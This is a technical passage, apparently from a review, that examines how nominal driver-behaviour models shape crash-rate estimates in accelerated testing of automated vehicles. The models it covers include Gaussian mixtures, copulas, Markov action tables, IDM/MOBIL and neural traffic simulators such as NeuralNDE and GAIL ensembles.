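The single exponential has the smallest error only if the true distribution is exponential all the way into the tail. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, propose measuring sampling error by resampling the driving data with the classical bootstrap and reusing the finished simulation runs through likelihood ratios to see how much the estimated probability changes. Applied to the single exponential, this method would give an uncertainty close to 2.4% even if the true tail had a different shape.

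The result also depends on where the cuts go. Huang and colleagues set them by hand, and in the 2017 paper they say that how to place them systematically is an open question. In the 2016 paper they note that the fitted density for 1/TTC jumps at the cut, so two nearly identical cut-ins on either side of it can have noticeably different probabilities.

In their plots, the piecewise model follows the recorded distributions more closely than the single-family models do. For a vehicle with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, they estimate a crash probability of 7.4 in 10 million per lane change, with an 80% interval of 7.0 to 7.8. The 2016 lane-change study, which used the same 173,692 cut-ins, implies a probability nine times as high. Their paper doesn't test whether its better fit explains the difference. It reports that the single and piecewise models converge to similar estimates,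 but that comparison appears to be between two accelerated distributions under one nominal model, so the estimates must agree if the weights are right.

### Joint densities

Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic*, dropped the independence assumption, which they say earlier work had concluded from observation and "not strictly proved". They jointly fitted v_L, 1/TTC and 1/R with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of multivariate normal distributions. Each component has its own means and covariances, so the relationship between range and time to collision can change with speed. They truncated the normals at physical limits, such as zero for range. The BIC reached a local minimum at nine components, which gives the mixture 89 free parameters.

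The mixture gave a crash probability of about 1.15 per million cut-ins. After a million accelerated runs, the 95% interval was 1.02 to 1.97 per million. Its midpoint is 1.5, well above 1.15, so the estimate had probably not converged.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles*, used a Gaussian mixture over v_L, closing speed and 1/R. They took this density as known and used kernel methods only in a classifier that learns which cut-ins end in a crash. They don't give a figure for the crash probability, but they say plain simulation would need 12 billion runs, which implies a probability of about 2 per billion.

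All four studies test a vehicle with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking:

| Study | Nominal density | Crashes per million cut-ins | Miles per crash, at one cut-in per 7.64 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, lane change | Pareto and exponential | 6.7 (implied) | 1.15 million |
| Huang and colleagues, piecewise | Piecewise mixtures | 0.74 | 10 million |
| Huang and colleagues, joint density | Gaussian mixture with 1/TTC | 1.15 | 6.6 million |
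| Huang and colleagues, classifier | Gaussian mixture with closing speed | about 0.002 (implied) | more than 3 billion |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 3,000. The densities may not explain all of the difference, because the controllers may have had different settings. None of the four studies clearly isolates the effect of the density by testing one fixed controller under two nominal models. Still, a normal distribution falls off faster than an exponential, so one would expect a lower crash rate from a Gaussian mixture whose components fit mostly ordinary driving.

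### Kernel densities and normalizing flows

Nonparametric methods avoid choosing a family. A kernel density estimate places a small bump K, usually a normal curve, on each of the n observations and averages them:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The kernel width h controls how smooth the estimated density is. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (2021) uses a kernel density estimate to generate test scenarios for automated vehicles.

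A kernel estimate follows the data closely where there are many observations, but beyond the most extreme one it consists only of the tails of the bumps. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) works with about 2,900 cut-ins. If they came from the exponential distribution in the worked example, 88% of samples of that size would contain no cut-in above the crash threshold of 1 per second, and the largest value would typically be around 0.8. With bumps 0.02 wide, that largest value is ten standard deviations from the threshold, and the estimated crash probability is almost zero. With bumps 0.1 wide, the estimate is 65% too high on average. The estimated crash rate therefore depends largely on the bump width h, which the usual methods choose to fit the data as a whole.

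The same study compares kernel estimates with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform a simple distribution, such as a normal, through invertible steps. Unlike many other generative networks, flows can be used to compute weights because the density of any point can still be calculated. The vehicle under test is a driver model based on the Fuzzy Safety Model, which grades how unsafe a situation is instead of using a single threshold. The study describes each cut-in by four parameters and, like the 2016 model, holds the other car's speed constant. To measure how much the estimated collision risk depends on sample size, it starts with 10% of the data, or 292 cut-ins, and adds more in stages, repeating each stage 50 times with different random selections. This method cannot measure the difference between the estimate from all 2,900 cut-ins and the real risk, because there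 is no larger data set for comparison.

### Copulas and dependence in the tail

A copula separates the shape of each variable from the way the variables move together. By Sklar's theorem, any joint density of two continuous variables can be written as

f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) f₂(x₂) c(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

where f₁ and f₂ are the separate densities, F₁ and F₂ the corresponding cumulative distributions, and c the copula density. An analyst can therefore fit a heavy-tailed distribution to one variable and a light-tailed one to another, then model the dependence on its own. With c = 1 the variables are independent, as range and time to collision are in the 2016 model at a given speed.

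*Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced copulas to this field. A worked example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a Gaussian copula for vehicles that intrude into the automated vehicle's path. The measured correlation is 0.24 between the intruder's offset and the depth of its intrusion, and −0.01 between its orientation and the automated vehicle's speed. The example fits this model only to cars and uses a separate one for other types of intruder.

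A correlation mostly describes ordinary cases. Whether extremes occur together is a separate property called tail dependence. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025), a study of risk in connected vehicles, notes that the normal copula lacks it. The t copula has it in both tails, the Gumbel copula in the upper tail and the Clayton copula in the lower. The choice matters for crashes that take two rare conditions at once, such as a very short gap and very hard braking. Suppose each condition occurs in one following episode in 10,000, and apply the correlation of 0.24 to them:

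| Model of dependence | Chance of both at once |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100 million |
| Normal copula, correlation 0.24 | about 1 in 4.5 million |
| t copula, same correlation, 4 degrees of freedom | about 1 in 70,000 |

All three models have the same marginal distributions, and the last two have the same correlation parameter. Checking each variable separately against the data would not distinguish the models, but a crash rate driven by this combination would differ by a factor of more than 60 between the two copulas.

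Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025) present the largest recent comparison in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*. They point out that a single normal copula imposes one overall direction of dependence and cannot represent several clusters or local effects in the tail. Vine copulas, which combine many two-variable copulas, can represent these features but become hard to interpret as variables are added. Reichenbächer and colleagues instead take the dependence from a Gaussian mixture and fit each variable's own distribution separately.

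They tested the new model on about 18 million events from Mercedes-Benz customer cars, in two scenarios based on UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In both, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The variables are the initial speeds, the gap and the braking, with small differences between the scenarios. The new model was more accurate than the normal copula in both scenarios. Compared with an ordinary Gaussian mixture, it was more accurate in one and comparable in the other. They measured accuracy by log-likelihood and by Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how far one set of points must be moved to match another. Both measures average over all events, so they can't be used to tell which model is best in the far tail.

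The cars sent a report only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation and the customer had agreed to share data. The reports contain far more hard braking than the Michigan recordings, but the fitted density describes driving only after a warning system has flagged the situation as critical. A simulation based on this density gives crashes per critical situation. Converting that to crashes per mile requires the number of such situations per mile, which changes whenever the manufacturer changes the warning threshold.

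## Step-by-step action tables for all surrounding vehicles

A probability density for one cut-in describes one car for a few seconds, so the tester must estimate the number of cut-ins per mile separately. Simulating continuous traffic, with dozens of cars around the vehicle under test, removes that step because the simulated drivers' behavior determines how often cut-ins and hard braking occur. The nominal model must specify what every driver does at every moment, so an error in it changes both how often dangerous situations arise and how they unfold.

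### Traffic as a Markov process

Feng and colleagues built such an environment for highways from the Michigan recordings. They treat traffic as a Markov process, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the road and not on how it came about. The state s(k) at time step k holds the position and speed of every vehicle, and u_i(k) is the action that background vehicle i takes. The probability of a whole test x is then

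P(x) = P(s(0)) × Π_k Π_i P(u_i(k) | s(k))

The product over k follows from the Markov assumption. The product over i requires the further assumption that all drivers choose simultaneously and independently. Feng and colleagues also limit what each driver responds to. For instance, a following car's acceleration depends only on the motion of that car and the one directly ahead.

*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes this structure as a Markov game, a process in which several agents act at once. The form suits importance sampling because P(x) is also the numerator of the weight. If the tester alters one driver's action at one step, only one factor changes.

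*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021), another study by members of the Michigan group, rebuilt the driving environment from about 8,200 hours of the same recordings. The simulation starts with around 60 vehicles on three lanes. A 400 m test at 30 m/s lasts about 13 seconds, so choosing one action per vehicle per second takes roughly 800 random draws.

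### From recorded frequencies to simulated drivers

Both studies sort every recorded moment into six categories: free driving, car following, cutting in ahead of another vehicle, and changing lanes with zero, one or two adjacent vehicles. They count how often drivers took each action in each state. If recorded cars were in a particular car-following state 500 times and braked at 1 m/s² in ten of those times, the table gives that action a probability of 2%.

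A driver has 33 possible actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, and 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s² in steps of 0.2. The simulation by Feng and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Place the first car of each lane at a random point in a starting zone, with a speed drawn from the recorded speeds.
2. Add the other cars one by one, drawing each gap and relative speed together from the combinations recorded at the neighboring car's speed.
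3. For each background vehicle, find the category that applies and draw one of the 33 actions from its table.
4. Move all vehicles forward by one second, and repeat from step 3 until a crash or the end of the test.

Yan and colleagues use nearly the same starting procedure. They give each car a 68% chance of starting in a following situation, and otherwise they place the next car more than 115 m away. They discard starting scenes that lead to a trivial initial collision.

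### Maneuvers with zero probability

No simulated driver brakes harder than 4 m/s², so a crash that needs harder braking by the car ahead has probability zero. Yan and colleagues keep all speeds between 20 and 40 m/s to match the filtered data, so a simulated car never stops or slows to city speed.

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the car behind copies the braking of the car ahead one second late. The gap shrinks by one second times the drop in speed. A simulated lead car can brake at 4 m/s² only until it reaches 20 m/s, which shrinks the gap by 10 m. A real driver who brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill shrinks it by 30 m. A car following at between 10 and 30 m would hit the real car but never the simulated one, so accelerated testing cannot recover these crashes.

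Simulated lane changes, by contrast, are probably more dangerous than real ones. The simulated car changes lanes within one second at constant speed, whereas a real lane change usually takes several seconds, so the vehicle under test gets less warning of a cut-in than it would on the road. The simulated driver also can't abort a lane change after noticing another car heading for the same space.

Choosing each vehicle's action independently within a step leaves out causes that affect several drivers at once. Suppose each of two neighboring drivers brakes hard in one second out of 10,000. If they act independently, both brake hard in the same second once in 100 million seconds. If both are reacting to the same debris on the road, this could happen as often as once in 10,000 seconds. Crashes in which the vehicle under test has no free lane to escape into depend on simultaneous actions like these.

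*Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, 2023) also explicitly assumes that an automated vehicle hardly changes how other people drive. The simulated drivers treat it as they would a human driver in the same position.

### Drivers without memory or character

A simulated driver draws a new acceleration at every step, regardless of the previous one. If braking at 3 m/s² or harder has a probability of one in 1,000 per second, three such seconds in a row have a probability of one in a billion, unless the changing state makes braking more likely. A real driver who has begun to brake hard usually keeps braking. The 2016 car-following model kept some of this persistence, but the action tables have none. They also cannot represent a driver who looks away from the road for three seconds.

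When each acceleration is drawn independently of earlier ones, the length of the step affects the result. Yang and colleagues give an example of a ten-second test with ten steps per second. If a simulation drew from the same acceleration table at that rate instead of once per second, the ten draws in each second would partly cancel. The spread in speed after one second would be only about a third as large, and large changes of speed would be much rarer.

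All drivers also share the same tables, which Yan and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the absence of trucks and other vehicle classes. Sharing tables can have a large effect on estimated crash rates when a crash takes two risky actions by one driver, such as a close cut-in followed by hard braking. Suppose a tenth of drivers take a risky action in one second out of 1,000 and the rest in one out of 100,000. The shared table contains only the average, 1.09 in 10,000, whether or not the same drivers stay risky from one second to the next. If every driver behaves like the average, the probability of two risky actions in successive seconds is 1.2 in 100 million. If the risky drivers stay risky, it is 10 in 100 million, more than eight times as high.

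### Sparse and empty states

Estimating action probabilities by counting requires enough readings in each state. For free driving and car following, Yan and colleagues divide speed into steps of 0.2 m/s and generally divide gaps into steps of 1 m. If relative speed also has steps of 0.2 m/s and runs from −10 to 10 m/s, car following has 100 speeds × 115 gaps × 100 relative speeds, or about 1.15 million states. The 8,200 hours contain about 295 million readings at ten per second, or an average of 257 per state. Successive readings are nearly identical, so this amounts to about 26 separate seconds per state for estimating the probabilities of 31 accelerations. Most readings fall in ordinary states, and the dangerous ones get far fewer.

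Suppose an action has a true probability of one in 10,000 in a state with 250 readings. In 97.5% of cases the action never appears in the readings, so the table excludes it. Otherwise it usually appears once, and the table's probability for it is 40 times too high. These errors largely cancel over many similar states, but the crash rate may depend on only a few of those states.

Yan and colleagues smooth the counts with a moving average, which fills some of the empty cells with values from neighboring cells. They leave out states where a crash is inevitable so that the smoothing doesn't spread probability into them.

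Where there are no data, the simulated drivers follow two classical formulas, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for following and MOBIL for changing lanes. This fallback covers a small share of driving time but probably a much larger share of the moments before a crash, because the recordings lack dangerous states. A vehicle under test that drives unlike a human will also cause unusual states more often. The estimated crash rate may therefore depend on these formulas more than one would expect from a method called "data-driven".

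### Drift and its correction

Small errors in the tables accumulate. If the average acceleration in the free-driving table is 0.01 m/s² too high, a twentieth of one bin, speeds rise by 6 m/s in ten minutes unless other entries offset the error. Yan and colleagues measured the effect in the last five minutes of 100 simulations, each 15 minutes long. They compared the simulated and recorded distributions of speeds and gaps using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

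| Simulated drivers | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action tables as counted | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| Action tables after correction | 0.147 | 0.197 |
| IDM in the SUMO simulator | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| Wiedemann 99 in the SUMO simulator | 0.629 | 0.691 |

SUMO is a widely used open-source traffic simulator, and Wiedemann 99 is another classical car-following model. For two normal distributions of equal width, a distance of 0.786 means their means are 2.8 standard deviations apart, and 0.147 means they are 0.4 apart. The uncorrected tables did worse on speed than either classical model, although they were built directly from the data. Feng and colleagues had simulated about 20,000 km with tables of the same kind and reported speeds and gaps very similar to those recorded, so the two studies' results differ on how badly uncorrected tables drift.

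The correction uses a property of Markov processes. After a long time, the share of vehicles in each state settles at a stationary distribution π, which satisfies πᵀP = πᵀ, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step. The action table F determines P. Yan and colleagues look for the table closest to the counted table F* whose stationary distribution equals the recorded one, π*:

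minimize ‖F − F*‖ subject to π*ᵀP(F) = π*ᵀ

The probabilities in F must also be non-negative and sum to one in each state. All the constraints are linear in F, so commercial software can solve the problem efficiently.

In a toy version, cars have only two speeds, slow and fast. In each second, a slow car speeds up with probability 0.012 and a fast car slows down with probability 0.008, so in the long run 60% of cars are fast. If errors in the data put both probabilities at 0.010, the simulated share of fast cars drifts to 50%. The closest pair of probabilities that restores 60% is 0.0115 and 0.0077, which are close to the true values.

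But 0.12 and 0.08 would also give 60%, with ten times as many changes of speed. The stationary distribution determines how much time cars spend at each speed, but not how abruptly they change speed. Crash rates depend on those changes, which the correction constrains only by keeping the new table close to the old one.

Yan and colleagues apply the correction to free driving and car following but leave the four lane-changing tables uncorrected. For car following, they assume the car ahead has reached its steady state. They did not test a vehicle in the uncorrected environment, so we can't tell from their results how much the correction changes the crash rate.

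The Hellinger distance is also insensitive to rare cases. A simulation that omitted the shortest 0.1% of gaps but was otherwise perfect would score 0.02, which would look like an excellent match even though most of the danger could lie in the missing gaps.

Lane changes provide a separate check. In the corrected environment, vehicles changed lanes once every 4.86 km (3 miles), close to the 4.45 km in an older US study of highway driving, but that study used a different data set. By the earlier estimate, Feng and colleagues' recordings contain only one lane change per 17 to 33 miles. Tables built from those counts should produce far fewer lane changes than the corrected environment did, and neither paper explains the difference.

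### Classical driver models as the nominal model

IDM predates these tables by two decades and needs only six parameters. It sets a driver's acceleration to

a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max b))

Here v is the speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap, Δv the closing speed, T the desired time gap, s₀ the gap at standstill and b a comfortable deceleration. The exponent δ controls how acceleration decreases as the speed approaches v₀. The version that Feng and colleagues use keeps s* at or above s₀.

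In the MOBIL lane-change model, a driver's utility is the acceleration gained by changing lanes, plus a politeness factor p times the combined change in acceleration for the old and new followers. Yan and colleagues set p to 0.1, require a utility of at least 0.2 m/s², and limit the braking a lane change can impose to 3 m/s². Under such a rule, the reckless cut-ins that accelerated testing is meant to find have probability zero.

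IDM fitted to the Michigan data keeps quite short gaps. Feng and colleagues also used IDM, with different settings, to control one of the automated vehicles they tested.

| | IDM fitted to Michigan drivers | IDM as a vehicle under test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.8 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Desired speed | 37 m/s | 33.3 m/s |
| Desired time gap | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Gap at standstill | 0.1 m | 2 m |
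| Comfortable deceleration | 1.3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Exponent | 3 | 4 |
| Settled gap at 30 m/s | 35 m | 65 m |

The last row follows from setting the acceleration and the closing speed to zero. Every modeled driver with the fitted parameters settles 35 m behind a car traveling at 30 m/s, while recorded drivers keep a wide range of gaps. This explains why the classical models score badly on gaps in the earlier comparison. Feng and colleagues also found that gaps clustered in this way when they simulated IDM with parameters others had fitted to drivers in Virginia and Shanghai.

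Random noise widens the spread only a little. Yan and colleagues make IDM stochastic by drawing the acceleration from a normal distribution centered on the formula's value, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². A car following steadily then brakes at 2 m/s² only about once in 76 billion draws, because that is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. Yan argues more generally that such symmetric noise does not match how people drive. Giving each simulated driver its own parameters would widen the spread of gaps and create stable driver types, which the shared tables also lack.

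IDM also avoids collisions by design. Suppose the tested version drives at 30 m/s, 20 m behind a car that is 10 m/s slower. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would be just enough to avoid a crash, but the formula gives 58 m/s². With any realistic limit on braking, the car therefore brakes early and as hard as it can. This suits IDM's original purpose, the study of traffic flow, but as a nominal model for crash rates, IDM leaves out nearly everything that makes human drivers crash.

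### 276 crashes and none

Yan and colleagues then tested an automated vehicle, controlled by IDM and MOBIL, in their corrected environment. It crashed 276 times in 5 million runs of 400 m each, about 1.24 million miles in total. It never crashed in the same number of runs in SUMO, where the background drivers followed the fitted IDM.

The 276 crashes correspond to about 2.2 per 10,000 miles, or one per 4,500 miles, with a sampling error of about 12% either way at 95% confidence. Feng and colleagues cite a human benchmark of one crash per 479,000 miles on highways, so the simulated rate is about 106 times as high. It is 118 times the overall US rate of police-reported crashes and 67 times the rate per crash-involved vehicle. Simulated crashes include light contacts that nobody would report to the police, but these would explain the difference only if there were dozens of them for each reported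 crash.

| Environment | Vehicle under test | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Action tables, Feng and colleagues | IDM and MOBIL | 513,000 |
| Corrected action tables, Yan and colleagues | IDM and MOBIL | 4,500 |
| SUMO with IDM drivers, Yan and colleagues | IDM and MOBIL | No crash in 1.24 million |
| US highways, cited by Feng and colleagues | Human drivers | 479,000 |

The top two rows suggest that the difference in crash rates comes from the environment. Yan and colleagues cite the earlier study as the source of their test vehicle. If they also kept that study's settings, the same controller crashed 114 times as often in one environment as in the other, so the controller cannot explain the difference. If they instead used the parameters fitted to human drivers, the vehicle would follow at roughly half the distance, which could explain part of the difference. The simulation's 4 m/s²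 braking limit may also apply to the test vehicle, although a real car on a dry road can brake about twice as hard.

The starting scenes could explain the whole crash rate. The 276 crashes in 5 million runs amount to one per 18,000 runs, and each run starts with newly drawn traffic and lasts about 13 seconds. If one starting scene in 18,000 led to an unavoidable crash a few seconds later, the simulation would produce this rate even if everyone drove perfectly, and discarding initial collisions would not remove these crashes. Longer runs would dilute this effect, and counting crashes by the second in which they occur would reveal it.

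Feng and colleagues' environment may have the opposite fault and produce far too few close cut-ins. In 2,000 km of simulation, no background vehicle cut in within 1.5 seconds' distance of either of the two vehicles they tested, which they attribute to the rarity of such events. Over that distance, the Ann Arbor sedans would have met about 160 closing-gap cut-ins at ranges of up to 75 m. Even if only one in ten of those was within 1.5 seconds' distance, the simulation should have produced about 16. If the environment does produce far too few, its agreement with the human crash rate is a coincidence.

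Simulating the background vehicles without an automated vehicle could show whether a problem lies in the environment or the controller. The background vehicles represent human drivers, so they should crash with one another at the human rate. If they crash a hundred times too often, the environment is wrong, but if their crash rate is right, the problem is more likely in the controller. Neither study reports the crash rate among background vehicles.

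Zero crashes in the 1.24-million-mile SUMO test don't rule out a realistic environment, because a driver with the human highway crash rate would be expected to have 2.6 crashes over that distance and would have none with a probability of about 7%. A better reason to doubt the simulation's realism is that its drivers follow rules designed to prevent collisions, so many more miles might still produce no crashes.

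The fault lies in the driver models rather than the simulator, since Liu and colleagues report realistic crash rates and crash types from TeraSim, which is built on SUMO. In the 2026 version of their method, the simulated drivers make errors based on crash statistics, in which 41% of errors are in recognition, 33% in decisions and 11% in performance, and 7% are due to sleep. Liu and colleagues then scale the probability of each error until the simulated mix of crash types is as close as possible to the real one.

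The scaling assumes that the crash rate from an error is proportional to how often drivers make it, which is reasonable when a single error causes the crash. But when a crash requires errors by two drivers, such as one who cuts in without looking and one behind who is distracted, doubling both error rates quadruples the number of crashes.

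## Neural traffic models and their adjustment to crash records

An action table has no entry for a traffic state that nobody recorded, and dangerous states are most often missing. A neural network can estimate a driver's next move in such a state from similar states in the data, and it can use the recent movements of dozens of vehicles at once. But driving logs contain very few crashes, and networks trained on them tend to produce simulated traffic with far too many. The Michigan group corrects this by adjusting its models until the simulated crash rate equals the recorded one. Because the adjustment uses the recorded human crash rate, that rate can no longer serve as a check on the simulation.

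### Learning the next move of every vehicle

In their 2023 roundabout study, Yan and colleagues built a model called NeuralNDE. Its main part is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Where a language model processes a sentence as a series of words or word fragments, NeuralNDE processes a traffic scene as a set of vehicles. Each step covers 0.4 seconds and works as follows:

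1. Take the positions and headings of up to 32 vehicles over the last five steps, or two seconds.
2. Pass them through four transformer layers, which relate each vehicle's movement to that of every other vehicle.
3. Compute a mean and a variance for each vehicle's next position, and a single value for its heading.
4. Draw each position from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, move the vehicles, and repeat.

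Training compares the predictions with what the recorded drivers did next. For each predicted quantity, the network minimizes

ln σ + (μ − a)² / (2σ²)

where a is the recorded value, μ the predicted mean and σ the predicted standard deviation. A larger σ reduces the penalty for missing the recorded value but increases the first term. The network therefore ends up with a wide distribution where drivers are hard to predict and a narrow one where they are not.

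The two seconds of history give simulated drivers some persistence, which the action tables lack. The network can distinguish a car that has been braking for a second from one that has not. To simplify training, Yan and colleagues assume no correlation between the variables, so the draws in step 4 are still independent. Two drivers can react to the same past events but can't coordinate within a step.

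A single normal distribution also fits some decisions badly. If half the drivers waiting at a roundabout stay where they are in the next step and the other half move forward 0.4 m, the best-fitting normal has a mean of 0.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The most likely simulated move is then 0.2 m, which no real driver makes. Yan and colleagues note that the network could predict several normal distributions instead of one.

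### Why imitation alone produces too many crashes

The recorded crash rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout is 1.21 per 10,000 km. At 7 m/s, a car covers 2.8 m in one 0.4 s step, so drivers there have about one crash per 3 million steps. If two cars pass with 1 m between them, and the network predicts the sideways position of each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.28 m and the cars overlap in about one step out of 5,000. Reducing that to one in 3 million would require a standard deviation of 0.14 m for each position. In this example, an excess of 0.06 m in the standard deviation produces hundreds of false crashes for each real one.

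Training does little to remove this excess. If a network makes a one-in-a-million action ten times too likely, the crash rate could rise tenfold, but the average loss per step rises by less than 0.00001, which is too small to notice next to the errors in predicting ordinary driving.

Errors also accumulate. A slightly wrong move puts a car in a position that is rare in the data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse, and nearby cars then react to its strange behavior. Yan and colleagues call this distribution shift. Their example is SimNet, an earlier simulator trained by imitation, which had a crash rate well above that of real traffic.

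Adversarial training reduces the drift. While the main network learns to drive, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell simulated trajectories from recorded ones. The training loss penalizes the main network whenever the discriminator succeeds. Yan and colleagues run the simulation forward for several steps during training, which makes it easy to detect cars that leave the road or wander between lanes. But their discriminator receives one vehicle's trajectory at a time, so it can detect a swerve but cannot directly detect that two cars occupy the same space.

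### An ensemble of imitated highway drivers

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues had already used adversarially trained driver models for accelerated testing in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They trained the models on NGSIM, a set of highway videos from the US Department of Transportation, and simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with five surrounding cars and one vehicle under test.

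The method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from real data, and the driver network receives a reward for actions that look real. The network's inputs are the simulated car's speed and lane position and the readings of 20 simulated lidar beams, which measure the distance to other cars and how fast it is changing. The network outputs a mean and a variance for the throttle and for the steering, and the simulator samples the action from the resulting distributions.

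A single network would represent one typical driver. To get a range of drivers, O'Kelly and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) of the last layer. The last layer has 404 weights, which matches 100 neurons and a constant feeding four outputs. The ensemble had fewer than 404 networks, too few to estimate all the covariances directly, so they used the graphical lasso, which assumes that most pairs of weights are unrelated once the others are known.

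The nominal model, which they call the base distribution, combines this normal distribution with a starting scene:

| Quantity | Range or distribution | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 80 to 120 m from its start | Postulated |
| Offset from the lane center | −0.25 to 0.25 m | Postulated |
| Heading relative to the lane | −3.6 to 3.6 degrees | Postulated |
| Initial speed | 10 to 20 m/s | Postulated |
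| 404 network weights | Multivariate normal | Fitted to the ensemble |

Each of the first four variables follows a symmetric Beta distribution over its range, with density falling to zero at both ends. The probability that a car starts at 25 m/s, or 10 m behind the group, is zero. These ranges directly affect the crash rate, because six cars within 40 m of road can easily start too close together.

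The spread of the 404 weights is also hard to interpret. Networks in an ensemble differ because of imperfect training and limited data, not because real drivers differ. With ten times as much data, the networks would probably agree more closely, making the simulated drivers more alike even though real drivers would vary as much as before. All five surrounding cars also share one draw of the weights. If a tenth of the draws produced aggressive drivers, two neighboring cars would both be aggressive in 10% of runs, compared with 1% if each car had its own draw.

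O'Kelly and colleagues measure danger by the smallest time to collision in a run, calculated from the center of the tested vehicle, so the value stays above zero even in a crash. In 1.3 million unaccelerated runs, they found a minimum of 0.14 seconds or less in about 12 runs per million, and 0.20 seconds or less in about 1,860 per million. Raising the threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds therefore increases the estimated probability about 150-fold. The threshold also doesn't cleanly separate crashes from near misses, since their supplementary videos include one run with a crash and one without, both with a minimum of 0.23 seconds.

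O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that the base distribution can be estimated. They add that the method can still find dangerous scenarios worth fixing when the base distribution is wrong. That is a good reason to use the method to find faults, but doesn't support the estimated rate. As evidence that GAIL drivers behave like people, they cite earlier work on the same highway data that compared, among other things, collision and hard-braking rates.

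### Which networks give the probabilities that weights need

An importance-sampling weight requires the probability of each simulated action under the nominal model. Whether a network provides it depends on the form of its output:

| Type of network | Can a tester compute the probability of an action? |
|---|---|
| Outputs a normal distribution | Yes, from the formula for the normal density |
| Outputs probabilities for a fixed list of actions | Yes, directly |
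| Normalizing flow | Yes, by reversing the transformation |
| Variational autoencoder, which draws hidden variables and turns them into motion | Only by integrating over the hidden variables |
| Diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories over many steps | Only approximately, with a lot of extra computation |
| Generator that turns random noise directly into a trajectory | Generally not |

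Adversarial training alone does not show which type a model is. Models of the last type in the table are usually trained with an adversary, but so are NeuralNDE and the driver models of O'Kelly and colleagues, which both output normal distributions.

A tester can also avoid action probabilities altogether by altering the random numbers that go into the simulation. If z stands for all the random numbers behind a run, the run is a fixed function of z, and its weight is the nominal density of z divided by the accelerated one. This works for every type in the table. O'Kelly and colleagues do something similar by altering only the starting scene and the network weights ξ. The probability of each later action given ξ is the same in the nominal and accelerated models, so those factors cancel:

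weight = [p(start) × p(ξ)] / [q(start) × q(ξ)]

The disadvantage is that changing ξ gives the tester less control. It makes drivers generally more aggressive, whereas a tester who can compute action probabilities can make one car brake at a chosen moment.

### How NeuralNDE decides which crashes to allow

NeuralNDE adds a conflict critic and a safety mapping network to its transformer to lower the crash rate. At every step, the critic checks whether the sampled positions would make two vehicles overlap. If they would, it accepts the crash with a set probability, called the acceptance probability. If it rejects the crash, the safety mapping network moves the vehicles to the nearest safe positions.

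Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probabilities in two stages. They start with one probability for all crashes, run the simulation and rescale:

new probability = old probability × (recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If an acceptance probability of 1% gives four times too many crashes, the next round uses 0.25%. They repeat this until the rates agree. Then they give each crash type j its own probability:

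p(j) = uniform probability × (recorded share of type j / simulated share of type j)

For example, with invented numbers, suppose the uniform probability is 1% and the simulation produces this mix of crashes:

| Crash type | Simulated share | Recorded share | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Rear-end | 30% | 50% | 1.67% |
| Sideswipe | 20% | 20% | 1% |

The overall acceptance probability stays at 1%, so the crash rate doesn't change, and the mix now matches the records.

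The safety mapping network is another transformer, trained to copy a physical rule. When two vehicles are about to collide, the rule applies a repulsive force between them, and each vehicle responds along its own direction of travel. Yan and colleagues report that this network reduces the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude, so without it the learned driving model must crash hundreds or thousands of times too often. If the factor were 1,000, the hand-written rule would prevent 999 of every 1,000 crashes the driving model produced, and the driving model would have little influence on how dangerous moments end.

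The rule also acts late, because the critic checks only one step ahead and so corrects a car within 0.4 seconds of impact. In that time, braking at 10 m/s² holds a car back by only 0.8 m, so any larger correction implies braking harder than a real car can. Yan and colleagues compare speeds, distances and yielding behavior with the recorded data, but not accelerations, which would show whether such corrections are common.

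The critic and the mapping network also make the weights harder to calculate, because many drawn positions can lead to the same corrected position. But the acceptance probability is known, so if a tester raised it from 0.1% to 10%, each accepted crash would get a weight of 0.01 and each rejected one a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. Yan and colleagues propose using NeuralNDE in accelerated testing but do not test an automated vehicle in it.

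### The roundabout test

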